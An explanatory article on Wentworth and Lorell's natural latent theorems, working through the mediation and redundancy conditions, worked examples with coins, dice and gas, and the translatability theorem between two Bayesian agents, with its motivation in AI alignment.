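# Natural latents: the theorems and their prospects as a foundation for a theory of abstraction

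## What question are natural latents meant to answer?

A natural latent is a summary variable that accounts for all the dependence between several parts of the world, and that an observer can also work out from any one of those parts. Temperature is the standard example. An observer can measure it from any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium, and once they know it, studying one chunk tells them nothing more about a distant one. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend), have published theorems about such variables since 2023. The theorems are meant to answer which of one agent's concepts must have a counterpart in another's when the two agents predict the same things but explain them differently.

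Two agents, Alice and Bob, watch the same world and agree on the odds of any bet they could settle by looking. In the toy case from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks that a long list of numbers comes from repeated rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a big, complicated neural network. Alice's model contains the die's bias, which neither of them ever sees. Bob's network has many internal activations, none of them labelled "bias". The question is whether something in Bob's network must encode the bias anyway.

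The things both agents can see, here the rolls, are called observables and written X1, X2 and so on. A latent variable, or latent, written Λ, is a quantity in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* treats even one particular ball as a latent, because a toddler receives visual and tactile data and her brain infers the ball to make sense of them. The general concept of a ball is even further from the data. If nearly every concept in a working model of the world is a latent, then translating concepts between minds means translating latents.

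Alice and Bob are idealised Bayesian agents. Each holds a probability distribution over everything in its model and updates it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* reconstructs Wentworth as claiming that a Bayesian model approximates the behaviour of brains and trained networks well, whatever their underlying machinery, and that the approximation is better for minds that have had more selection pressure and resources.

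A smaller example shows how much two models can differ internally while making the same predictions. Someone flips a coin twice. In Alice's model, the coin came from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half land tails 90% of the time. In Bob's model, the first flip is fair and the second matches it with probability 0.82. Both models give two heads a 41% chance, two tails 41%, and each mixed outcome 9%, so no bet on these two flips could distinguish them. Yet Alice's model has a hidden variable, the coin's type, that Bob's lacks.

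### Quine's problem and the everyday evidence

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) write in *Natural Latents* that models which make exactly the same falsifiable predictions can have radically different internal structures. They call this a problem of indeterminacy and credit the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising it. The 1975 paper of his that they cite is about scientific theories and is more guarded than their summary. Suppose someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The new text contradicts the old one but predicts exactly the same observations, since neither word occurs in a report of an observation. Quine thought this proved very little, because an ordinary person would call the two texts one theory in two vocabularies. He was interested in theories that make the same predictions but can't be turned into each other by any reinterpretation of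 their terms, "however devious". He wrote that it was "an open question" whether our own system of the world must have rivals of that kind.

Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, has since answered it for a large class of theories. If a consistent theory has axioms that a computer could list and postulates infinitely many theoretical entities, then it has a rival that contradicts it, has the same observational consequences and is not just a rewording of it. The proof idealises a theory as a set of sentences in formal logic whose vocabulary splits cleanly into an empirical and a theoretical part. Norton (2003) thinks the general thesis that evidence always underdetermines theory is speculation that rests on a poor account of induction. That dispute matters less here, because even if good inductive reasoning favoured one of the two coin models, Alice still would not know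 which of them Bob has in his head.

Quine also held a separate thesis, the indeterminacy of translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, it says that there may be several equally correct ways of translating a language that differ in more than style. Where one translator writes "There's a rabbit", another could write "There are undetached rabbit parts", and asking the speaker would not help, since her answer could also be translated either way. Wentworth and Lorell's question is closer to the one in the 1975 paper. They ask whether some function computes Alice's latent from Bob's, much as Quine asked whether some rule rewrites one theory's terms in the other's. By that standard the two rabbit sentences are equivalent, because anyone who knows one knows the other, so the question does not depend on what a word refers to in Quine's sense.

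Wentworth and Lorell respond to the philosophical possibility by pointing out that language works at all, and that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* uses a counting argument to show how odd that is. Suppose that a child's visual input is a million bits, and that any yes-or-no rule over such inputs might be the meaning of "dog". There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and a rule has to give an answer for each, so singling out one rule takes 2^1,000,000 bits. A labelled example supplies about one bit, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, while the observable universe has only something like 2^266 atoms. The child must therefore already have a short list of candidate meanings when she learns the word, and the people she talks to must have nearly the same list.

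Wentworth and Lorell add evidence from machines. Neural networks seem to contain a good deal of structure that people can interpret, and researchers have had some success in grafting and merging different networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. But agreement among people is a poor guide to other kinds of minds, because people share a brain plan and a human upbringing. Language models, as *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out, have mostly observed human text rather than the physical world, so the text itself may be why their concepts resemble ours. Even if minds do tend to agree, Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee, in the form of a condition that Alice can check in her own model and that makes her concept translatable whichever latent Bob uses to explain the same observables.

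### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The translation question grew out of a broader conjecture, which Wentworth set out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He divided it into three claims, which he called abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most systems in the physical world, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, the positions of the molecules in a resistor make no difference to a distant part of the circuit, because noise in between wipes out that information and leaves only the rule that voltage equals current times resistance.

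Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds, natural or artificial, learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence could hold without human-compatibility. The world might have excellent low-dimensional summaries that every capable machine learns but that no human language has words for.

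Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. He proposed simulating a realistic system in low-level detail, computing what information survives at a distance, and checking whether it is low-dimensional and whether a person would recognise it. He called convergence more mathematical, since it involves proving which learners acquire which summaries in which environments. At the time, though, he was not sure what the theorems should state and expected experiments to help him find out. A theorem also covers only the learners that meet its premises, and whether a given brain or network meets them is also an empirical question. The natural latent theorems belong to the convergence part of the programme. They have no bearing on whether most physical systems have a summary as simple as a gear's angle, or on whether people's words refer to such summaries.

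### Why alignment researchers care

People state their goals in terms of friends, trees and pantomimes, and they cared about such things long before anyone had heard of the quantum fields that make them up. So the inputs to human goals are latents in human models of the world, not low-level physical states. Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. A machine that is to pursue a human goal needs an internal counterpart of the concepts in which its makers express that goal. Suppose the machine predicts the world as well as they do but, like Bob's coin model, has no internal variable for coin type. Then nothing inside it could serve as the input to a goal about coin types. The machine's own goals must also be defined in terms of the concept itself, so it isn't enough for it to represent "the thing that humans call a tree" as a fact about how humans talk.

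Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, meets the same obstacle. Researchers often try to reduce a network to a simpler equivalent circuit. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* places most of the value for alignment in the harder task of matching structures inside the network with things outside it that humans also represent. A researcher who has a simplified circuit may still not know which part of it represents a tree.

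If the natural abstraction hypothesis were true in full, a wide range of AI systems would learn roughly the concepts that human goals depend on, and researchers could specify those concepts precisely. Wentworth expected this to simplify alignment greatly. Similar questions arise outside AI. A physicist would like to know which concepts of a present theory will survive in its successor, the way Newtonian gravity survives as a limit of general relativity, and a psychologist would like a rigorous reason for choosing the factors in a factor model.

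### Information theory and the diagrams

The theorems use a few standard quantities, all measured in bits, and the two flips of the coin from Alice's bag illustrate most of them. Let Λ be the coin's type, heads-heavy or tails-heavy, and let X1 and X2 be the flips.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability P(x),

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x).

Before Alice knows which type of coin she has, the first flip is equally likely to land heads or tails, so its entropy H(X1) is 1 bit. If she knows that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a flip of it has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, since she can usually guess the result. A variable whose value is certain has an entropy of zero.

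Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one learns X. For the coins, H(X1|Λ) is 0.469 bits. For variables with finitely many values, H(Y|X) is zero exactly when Y is a function of X, so it is the natural measure of how well one agent's latent translates into another's. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell fitted the same clustering model twice, from different starting points, to measurements of about 150 iris flowers. The cluster label had an entropy of about 1.57 bits in each run. Given the label from one run, only 0.22 bits of uncertainty remained about the label from the other, so the two sets of clusters matched well but not perfectly.

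Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The first flip and the type of coin share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The two flips share less, 0.320 bits, because one flip gives information about the other only by giving information about the type of coin. X always gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is fixed, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. With a heads-heavy coin, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the product rule also holds for the other outcomes and the other type of coin. If the type of coin is unknown, the rule fails, because the chance of two heads is 0.41 and independence would make it 0.25. Conditional independence is equivalent to zero conditional mutual information,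 I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0, where I(X1;X2|Λ) is the information one flip gives about the other once the type of coin is known.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for a true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 (P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed per draw to record draws from P in a code designed for Q. Suppose Carol assumes that the two flips are independent flips of a fair coin, and so gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 25%. The divergence of the true probabilities (41%, 41%, 9% and 9%) from hers is 0.320 bits. This equals the mutual information between the flips, as it always does when Q is the product of the separate distributions, because such a Q leaves out exactly the dependence between the flips. The divergence is not a distance, since the order of the two distributions matters. If the truth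 is a fair coin and the model allows only heads, the divergence is infinite, but with the roles reversed it is 1 bit.

The last tool is the Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Wentworth and Lorell read each diagram as an equation. Every variable contributes one factor, its probability given the variables whose arrows point into it, so the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 stands for

P(Λ, X1, X2) = P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ).

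This diagram means that the flips are conditionally independent given the coin. An arrow allows a dependence but does not require one, so three mutually independent variables also satisfy the diagram. When a distribution does not satisfy the equation, the diagram's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the right-hand side. For Alice's coins, the diagram above has zero error, while a diagram of the two flips with no arrows has an error of 0.320 bits.

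The diagram Y ← X → Y, with the same variable at both ends, means that X determines Y. Treat the two Ys as copies that always agree. The true probability of seeing x together with y in both copies is P(x)P(y|x), but under the diagram it is P(x)P(y|x)P(y|x). The ratio of the two is 1/P(y|x), and the average of its logarithm is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). This is the diagram's error, and it is zero when Y is a function of X. For Alice's bag, the diagram Λ ← X1 → Λ has an error of 0.469 bits, which is her remaining uncertainty about which type of coin she has after a single flip.

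## What is a natural latent?

A latent Λ is natural over some observables when it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the observables are independent of one another once Λ is fixed. For two observables the formula is

P(X1, X2|Λ) = P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ),

and the diagram is X1 ← Λ → X2. The diagram's error is I(X1;X2|Λ). With more observables the right-hand side simply has more factors. The type of coin in Alice's bag mediates exactly between her two flips.

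Redundancy means that each observable alone is enough to determine Λ. In the deterministic version, an observer who sees one observable must have almost no uncertainty left about Λ:

H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε.

The diagrams are Λ ← X1 → Λ and Λ ← X2 → Λ. The stochastic version asks for less. It allows the observer to remain uncertain about Λ, as long as the other observable would not help:

I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε and its mirror image I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε.

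Here the diagrams are X1 → X2 → Λ and X2 → X1 → Λ. For Alice's coins, the deterministic error is the 0.469 bits of uncertainty that remain after one flip, and the stochastic error is the 0.211 of those bits that a second flip would remove on average.

The deterministic and stochastic versions treat noise in the latent differently. Suppose Alice redefines her latent as the type of coin together with the result of tossing an unrelated coin. The deterministic error rises by one bit, because flips of the original coin give no information about the unrelated toss. The stochastic error stays the same, because the second flip of the original coin gives no information about that toss either. A good deterministic natural latent is always a good stochastic one, since the second observable can't remove more uncertainty about the latent than the first leaves. The converse is much harder to prove.

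Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A copy of X1 mediates perfectly, because fixing X1 leaves no variation in it that could correlate with X2. A constant is perfectly redundant, because its value is known without looking at any observable. Mediation requires Λ to include everything the observables share, and redundancy requires it to leave out anything that only one of them has.

### An exact case and a leaky one

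Let X1 and X2 each take the values 1 to 4, with these joint probabilities:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The pair (X1, X2) always falls in the low block (both values 1 or 2) or the high block (both 3 or 4). Let Λ be the block label. Either observable alone determines the label, so redundancy holds exactly in both versions. Within a block all four pairs are equally likely, so once the label is known, X1 gives no further information about X2, and mediation holds exactly too. The label carries 1 bit, which is all the information the two observables share. Each observable also has a private bit (whether it is odd or even), which the natural latent leaves out.

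Now let the blocks disagree 1% of the time. Each of the eight cells that used to hold 1/8 now holds 0.12375, and each of the eight empty cells holds 0.00125. The two observables no longer always point to the same label, so the latent has to follow one of them. Let it be the block of X1. Then H(Λ|X1) is still zero. Someone who sees only X2 will guess the label wrong once in a hundred times, so

H(Λ|X2) = −0.99 log2 0.99 − 0.01 log2 0.01 ≈ 0.081 bits.

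Mediation still holds exactly, because both values of X1 in a block give the same distribution over X2. The stochastic errors are also 0.081 and 0 because this latent contains no noise.

Whether 0.081 bits is good depends on the alternatives. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, work out the errors of two latents that exist for any pair of observables, the constant and the copy. The constant fails only on mediation, by I(X1;X2). The copy of X1 fails only on the redundancy condition for X2, by H(X1|X2). For the leaky table the comparison looks like this, in bits:

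| Latent | Mediation error | H(Λ\|X1) | H(Λ\|X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Constant | 0.919 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 1.081 |

### When does an exact natural latent exist?

For the deterministic version, Wentworth and Lorell derive almost directly from the definition that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given some constraint that holds between them with certainty. Exact redundancy means that Λ is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, so f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. This equation is a constraint between the observables, like "both are low or both are high" in the first table. Exact mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given the value of that constraint. Conversely, if two observables are independent given the value of such a constraint, that value is a natural latent.

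Allowing noise in the latent does not widen the class. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) gives an argument based on paths through the table. If stochastic redundancy holds exactly, then once X1 is fixed the distribution of Λ does not depend on X2, so all possible cells in a row share the same distribution over Λ. By the mirror condition, so do all possible cells in a column. The distribution of Λ therefore stays the same along any path that moves within rows and columns and lands only on possible cells. A block is a set of cells connected by such paths, so within a block Λ carries no information about where the pair falls. The only information Λ can carry about the observables is the block label, and mediation then requires X1 and X2 to be independent within each block.

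So if every combination of X1 and X2 is possible, however unlikely, the walk reaches the entire table and there is only one block. The latent then carries no information about the observables, and it is natural only if they are independent. The leaky table, with all sixteen cells positive, therefore has no exact natural latent. In the first table, moving any probability to the single cell X1 = 2, X2 = 3 is enough to lose the exact natural latent, because that cell shares a row with the low block and a column with the high one, and so joins them. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) states the general condition using a graph with a point for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and a line between any two values that can occur together. If the graph is connected, anything that satisfies exact stochastic redundancy must be independent of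 both observables.

The condition is even stricter for two yes-or-no observables. An informative exact natural latent exists only if each observable determines the other, because a 2×2 table with three or more possible cells is connected.

Almost any realistic model includes some measurement noise, which makes every combination of readings possible. The useful cases are therefore approximate, with probabilities close to zero in place of true zeros. But Csirmaz proves that when X1 and X2 are dependent inside some block, the mediation error and the two stochastic redundancy errors can't all come arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the latent. The limit depends on the table.

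### Temperature and conserved quantities

One example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, observed by someone who doesn't know its temperature. The observables are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in each of two chunks of the gas. A chunk with 10^20 atoms fixes the temperature to about one part in ten billion, so the two chunks give practically the same reading. If one indicates 10°C, the chance that the other indicates 20°C is negligible but not zero, which gives the near-empty cells. Mediation holds approximately because the molecules' chaotic motion scrambles any other information one chunk carries about the other. The chunks must be some distance apart, because molecules on either side of a shared boundary have just collided with one another and are not independent even given the temperature.

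The natural latent here depends on the observer's uncertainty as well as on the gas. Someone who already knew the temperature precisely would regard the chunks as independent, so for that person a constant would be a natural latent. Someone who knew neither the temperature nor the pressure would need both in the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell's other physical case is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Let X1 be the state now and X2 the state T steps later. If one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over those T steps while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, the conserved part is an approximate natural latent between X1 and X2. An example is a gas molecule in a building with two rooms connected by a pinhole. After a minute, the molecule is almost certainly in the same room, but its position within that room is unpredictable. If each room has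 two equally likely halves and the molecule has a 1% probability of changing rooms in that minute, the probabilities are the same as in the leaky table, and the error is again 0.081 bits.

If T is a millisecond, the molecule is still close to where it was, so knowing the room leaves most of the dependence unexplained and mediation fails. If T is a year, the molecule is equally likely to be in either room, whichever it started in, and the only natural latent left is a constant. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) describes the blocks of any table in the same way. If we alternately redraw X2 from its distribution given X1 and X1 from its distribution given X2, the blocks are the sets of values that this process can never leave.

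### Two flips are too few

The unknown bias of a coin fails as a natural latent for two flips, though it seems an obvious candidate. Suppose any bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The flips then come up both heads with probability 1/3, both tails with probability 1/3, and mixed in each order with probability 1/6, so they share only 0.082 bits of information. The bias mediates exactly, but a single flip is poor evidence about it. A second flip adds another 0.197 bits, and each stochastic redundancy condition fails by that much. Using a copy of the first flip as the latent gives a much larger error, 0.918 bits. A constant latent has the smallest error of the three, since it only leaves the 0.082 shared bits unexplained. Alfred and Jeremy searched numerically over latents, including noisy ones, for two yes-or-no variables with even odds, and found nothing better than the constant for weakly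 related pairs like this one.

This error is almost the same size as the leaky table's 0.081 bits, but the block label in that table accounts for all of the 0.919 bits that the observables share, while the constant accounts for none of the dependence between the flips. The size of an error can therefore mislead unless it is compared with the amount of information the observables share.

### One observable or all but one

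A single roll of a die gives almost no information about its bias, even though 1,000 rolls together give a decent estimate. The bias therefore fails redundancy as defined above, which has to hold for every single observable. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker condition, under which all the observables but one must give about the same information about Λ as all of them together. The bias easily satisfies this condition, because 999 rolls give about as good an estimate as 1,000. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* calls the weaker condition weak redundancy and the condition on every single observable strong redundancy. The temperature of a bucket of water at equilibrium satisfies the strong condition, because a thermometer in any one part of the bucket can measure it.

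The same post compares strong and weak redundancy in a simple system. A hidden quantity follows a standard normal distribution, and 24 instruments each measure it with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The hidden quantity mediates exactly between the readings. Its strong redundancy error is 2.139 bits, the information about it that the other 23 readings add to any one reading. Its weak redundancy error is 0.030 bits, the information about it that the last reading adds to the other 23.

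Weak redundancy does far better on those figures, but it imposes one condition per observable, and Wentworth and Lorell's proven error bounds grow with the number of observables. Suppose the latent is which side a coin of unknown bias favours. After 999 of 1,000 flips, an observer is still uncertain about it by 0.041 bits on average, because the coin might be almost fair. Adding up 1,000 errors of that size gives a bound of 41 bits, which is useless for a latent that holds only one bit. Treating the first 500 flips as one observable and the second 500 as another solves this problem. Each half leaves slightly more uncertainty, 0.058 bits, but the two errors add up to only about 0.12 bits. Grouping also makes strong redundancy attainable. In the system of 24 instruments, the error falls from 2.139 bits for a single reading to 0.493 for a group of twelve.

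That last figure hardly improves with more data. For a coin whose bias could be any number, 500 flips give about 3.9 bits of information about the bias and 1,000 flips give about 4.4. The gap stays near half a bit for any number of flips, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by the same factor. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, so its gap is about 2.5 bits. The temperature of two equal chunks of gas also has a half-bit gap. The error shrinks only relative to the amount of information each half gives.

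*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the natural latent as the die's bias "to reasonable precision", which suggests rounding it. Rounding improves redundancy, since both halves will nearly always give the same coarse figure. But it worsens mediation, because the halves also agree on some of the discarded digits. No choice of rounding brings both errors to zero. Wentworth and Lorell are right that the bias is an approximate natural latent over two halves, if "approximate" allows an error that extra rolls do not remove.

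The observed frequencies can't replace the bias as a natural latent, even though they can be counted and the bias can't be observed directly. Given the exact counts for 1,000 rolls and the results of the first 999, an observer can work out the last roll by seeing which count is one short. Mediation therefore fails by about 2.58 bits for a nearly fair die, the full entropy of a roll. Weak redundancy fails by the same amount, because 999 rolls can't determine the final counts, whereas the weak redundancy error for the bias is about 0.004 bits. Grouping the rolls doesn't make the counts a natural latent, since the totals and the first half's counts together determine the second half's.

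Changing one of a thousand rolls shifts an observed frequency by 0.1 percentage points. The exact frequency reflects that shift, but the bias is too uncertain to reveal it, because a thousand rolls fix the probability of each face only to within about 1.2 points. An agent that wants a latent it can compute from the rolls can resample, drawing a value for the bias at random from its distribution given all the rolls. The drawn value is as uncertain as the bias itself, so it does not reveal the last roll.

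## What do the core theorems prove?

An observer can tell from either of two distant chunks of gas whether the gas is hotter than 50°C. Suppose someone else explains the dependence between the chunks by the full history of all the gas between them, without mentioning temperature. That history must also determine whether the gas is hotter than 50°C. Wentworth and Lorell call the general result Mediator Determines Redund. If one latent mediates between the observables and another latent is a redund over them, then the mediator determines the redund.

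In the exact case, let Λ be the mediator and Λ' the redund. By exact redundancy, Λ' = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Fix the value of Λ. Mediation makes X1 and X2 independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ'.

### The proof with errors

When the conditions hold only approximately, the same reasoning works with entropies. By the definition of mutual information, the uncertainty about Λ' given Λ splits into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

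H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ, X1).

The remaining part is at most H(Λ'|X1), because extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty. The other part, I(Λ';X1|Λ), is what Λ' and X1 have in common beyond Λ. It can only grow if X2 joins Λ', and the chain rule for mutual information then splits it again:

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ', X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ, X2).

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most H(Λ'|X2), since X1 can't remove more uncertainty about Λ' than X2 leaves. Putting the pieces together gives

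H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

So the error is at most the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ'.

No general bound can use smaller multiples of these errors. Suppose two independent sensors each fail with probability 1%, and let Λ' be the record of which sensors have failed. A constant mediates exactly because the sensors are independent. Each sensor alone leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the record, all of it about the other sensor. The constant alone leaves 0.162 bits, exactly the sum of those two uncertainties.

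Every step above holds for any joint distribution of the four variables. This matters when the two latents come from different agents, because Alice's and Bob's models each specify how that agent's own latent depends on the observables, but neither specifies how the two latents depend on each other once the observables are known.

That gap is a problem for stochastic natural latents. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, and let Bob's latent be a third, independent flip. Alice's latent records whether Bob's flip matches X1. On its own, Alice's latent gives no information about X1 or X2, so it passes the stochastic redundancy test perfectly. But anyone who has both latents can work out X1, so Bob's latent fails to account for one full bit of what Alice's latent can reveal about the observables.

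Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 version used the stochastic definition and had to rule out such cases by also assuming that the two latents are independent given the observables. Alice can always satisfy this assumption by resampling her latent with fresh randomness, but even then her latent is only a function of Bob's plus some independent noise. Wentworth and Lorell later complained that this version had an "ugly and confusing caveat" attached to everything. The deterministic definition removes the need for that caveat. In the three-flip example, X1 and X2 each leave Alice's latent uncertain by a full bit, so it is far from being a redund and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

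### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records the median of the batch (in effect, which side came up more often), and flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median.

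Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, for which the two batches may well have different medians. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so roughly 6% of coins are too close to fair for the flips to settle the median, which is uncertain by up to one bit for each such coin.

Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. If we keep the two redundancy errors separate, the error for the first batch is zero and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The true figure is below this bound, at about 0.041 bits, because someone who knows the bias exactly can guess the median better than someone who has only seen another thousand flips.

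Neither latent in this example is natural to a good approximation. The median is a good redund but a poor mediator, since it fails to explain about 2.9 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share. The bias is a perfect mediator, but no batch determines it exactly. The theorem requires only one mediator and one redund, which can be different latents.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

The theorem applies to a natural latent both as a mediator and as a redund. Because a natural latent is a redund, every other mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that any other latent that accounts for the dependence between the observables must contain everything the natural latent contains. Because it is also a mediator, it determines every other redund and is therefore the largest redund.

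In the block table, a copy of X1 is a mediator that contains the block label and a private bit. A constant is a redund, and the block label determines it. Every exact mediator over that table determines the block label, and the block label determines every exact redund.

If two latents are both exactly natural over the same observables, each determines the other, so they are the same variable up to relabeling. If they are only approximately natural, the uncertainty about the first given the second is at most the second's mediation error plus the first's two redundancy errors. The leaky table has two equally good natural latents, the block of X1 and the block of X2. They disagree 1% of the time, and each leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the other, which equals the bound.

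The theorem also implies that a redund's entropy is at most I(X1;X2), the information the observables share, plus the two redundancy errors, because a constant is a mediator with error I(X1;X2). For the block label in the leaky table, this bound is 0.919 + 0.081 = 1 bit, which is the label's actual entropy.

### Alice and Bob

The translatability theorem of September 2025 applies all this to two agents. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions:

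- Alice and Bob agree on how to split some part of the world into observables X1 and X2. They may disagree about anything else.
- They assign the same joint distribution to X1 and X2. (The theorem can fail badly if their predictions match only roughly.)
- Alice's latent mediates between X1 and X2 in her model, and Bob's latent does so in his.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

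The mediation assumption requires the observables to be independent only according to each agent's own model, as Wentworth and Lorell confirmed in reply to a reader. The theorem still holds if Alice and Bob share the same mistaken predictions.

The "if" direction is Mediator Determines Redund, with Bob's latent as the mediator and Alice's as the redund. It also suggests how Alice can translate Bob's latent into her own. She has Bob's model generate an example of X1 from the value of his latent, then computes her latent from that example. When the conditions hold exactly, every example that Bob's model could generate gives the same value for Alice's latent.

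In symbols, with ΛA for Alice's latent and ΛB for Bob's, the guarantee is

H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ I(X1;X2|ΛB) + H(ΛA|X1) + H(ΛA|X2).

Alice's mediation error does not appear in the bound. She could use the median of the first batch as her latent, and every Bob whose latent mediates could still supply it to within 0.058 bits. This gives her some freedom over how much detail to ask for. If her latent is the tenth of the range from 0 to 1 in which the first batch's frequency of heads falls, it holds 3.3 bits, and the second batch leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about it. She gets more information across, but the error is larger. The detail has to be limited, because an exact real number such as the bias would take infinitely many bits to specify, which no finite batch could provide.

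The result partly resolves the toy case of Alice's die and Bob's neural network from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*. If Bob's activations mediate between two long batches of rolls, then together they must encode the die's bias to a moderate precision. But ΛB stands for all of Bob's latents at once, so the theorem does not imply that any single activation encodes the bias. It also does not imply that the function from Bob's latents to Alice's is easy to compute. For example, Bob could store an encrypted copy of X1, which would mediate as well as X1 itself and determine Alice's latent, but she could not use it without the key.

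Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. If the old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and its successor explains all the dependence between them with new latents, then any concept of the old theory that is natural over those two parts is a function of the new latents, whatever they turn out to be. Scientists can check whether a concept is natural without knowing the new theory, though they have to trust that it will explain the dependence completely.

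The error in the guarantee is an average over all possible outcomes. If Alice and Bob both learn of an event to which they had assigned a probability of 1%, their remaining uncertainty could be up to a hundred times the original bound, because all of the error may have come from that event. If the conditions hold exactly, the error is zero and stays zero after the update. Wentworth and Lorell expect updates on new evidence to cause problems when the conditions hold only approximately.

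### How much does the converse prove?

The "only if" direction follows from considering two latents that Bob could use. A copy of X1 always mediates, so if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X1. A copy of X2 also always mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X2 as well. These are the two redundancy conditions, and since the theorem assumes that her latent mediates, it is natural. If her translation error is at most ε for every latent of Bob's that mediates exactly, then each of her redundancy errors is at most ε. Conversely, redundancy errors of ε guarantee a translation error of at most 2ε, so the two conditions match up to a factor of two in the error.

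Commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's post pointed out that this argument depends heavily on its premises. The translation must work from every possible Bob, because success with one particular Bob does not prove redundancy. The argument must also assume that Alice's latent mediates, because a constant is a function of any latent but is usually not natural.

Some real models use a copy of X1 as a latent. An autoregressive model predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, so the earlier observables serve as latents. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* uses such a model as one of several ways to model the same data. These models rarely predict backwards as well. Suppose that every Bob predicts X2 from X1 and none predicts X1 from X2. In the block table, Alice could then use a copy of X1 as her own latent, and it would translate perfectly. It is not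 natural, because X2 leaves one bit of it undetermined, so the converse fails for a population of agents who all predict forwards.

Other restrictions on Bob are harmless, such as requiring his model to be economical. This is the idea behind condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which the same summary compares with natural latents. Condensation scores a model, for each group of observables, by the total entropy of the latents that contribute to that group. A good model needs barely more bits than the group itself contains. In the block table, X2 has 2 bits of entropy. Bob needs 3 bits if he uses a copy of X1 (2 for X1 and 1 more to pick out X2), but only 1 + 1 = 2 if he uses the block label. An economical Bob would therefore not copy either observable, so the standard proof of the converse does not apply to him.

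The conclusion survives anyway, by a different route. Let N be a natural latent, and suppose that Bob's permitted choices include N. Alice's guarantee then requires her latent to be nearly a function of N. Since N is nearly a function of X1, so is Alice's latent:

H(ΛA|X1) ≤ H(ΛA|N) + H(N|X1).

The same holds for X2. So the converse holds for any class of models, however realistic, that includes one whose latent is natural.

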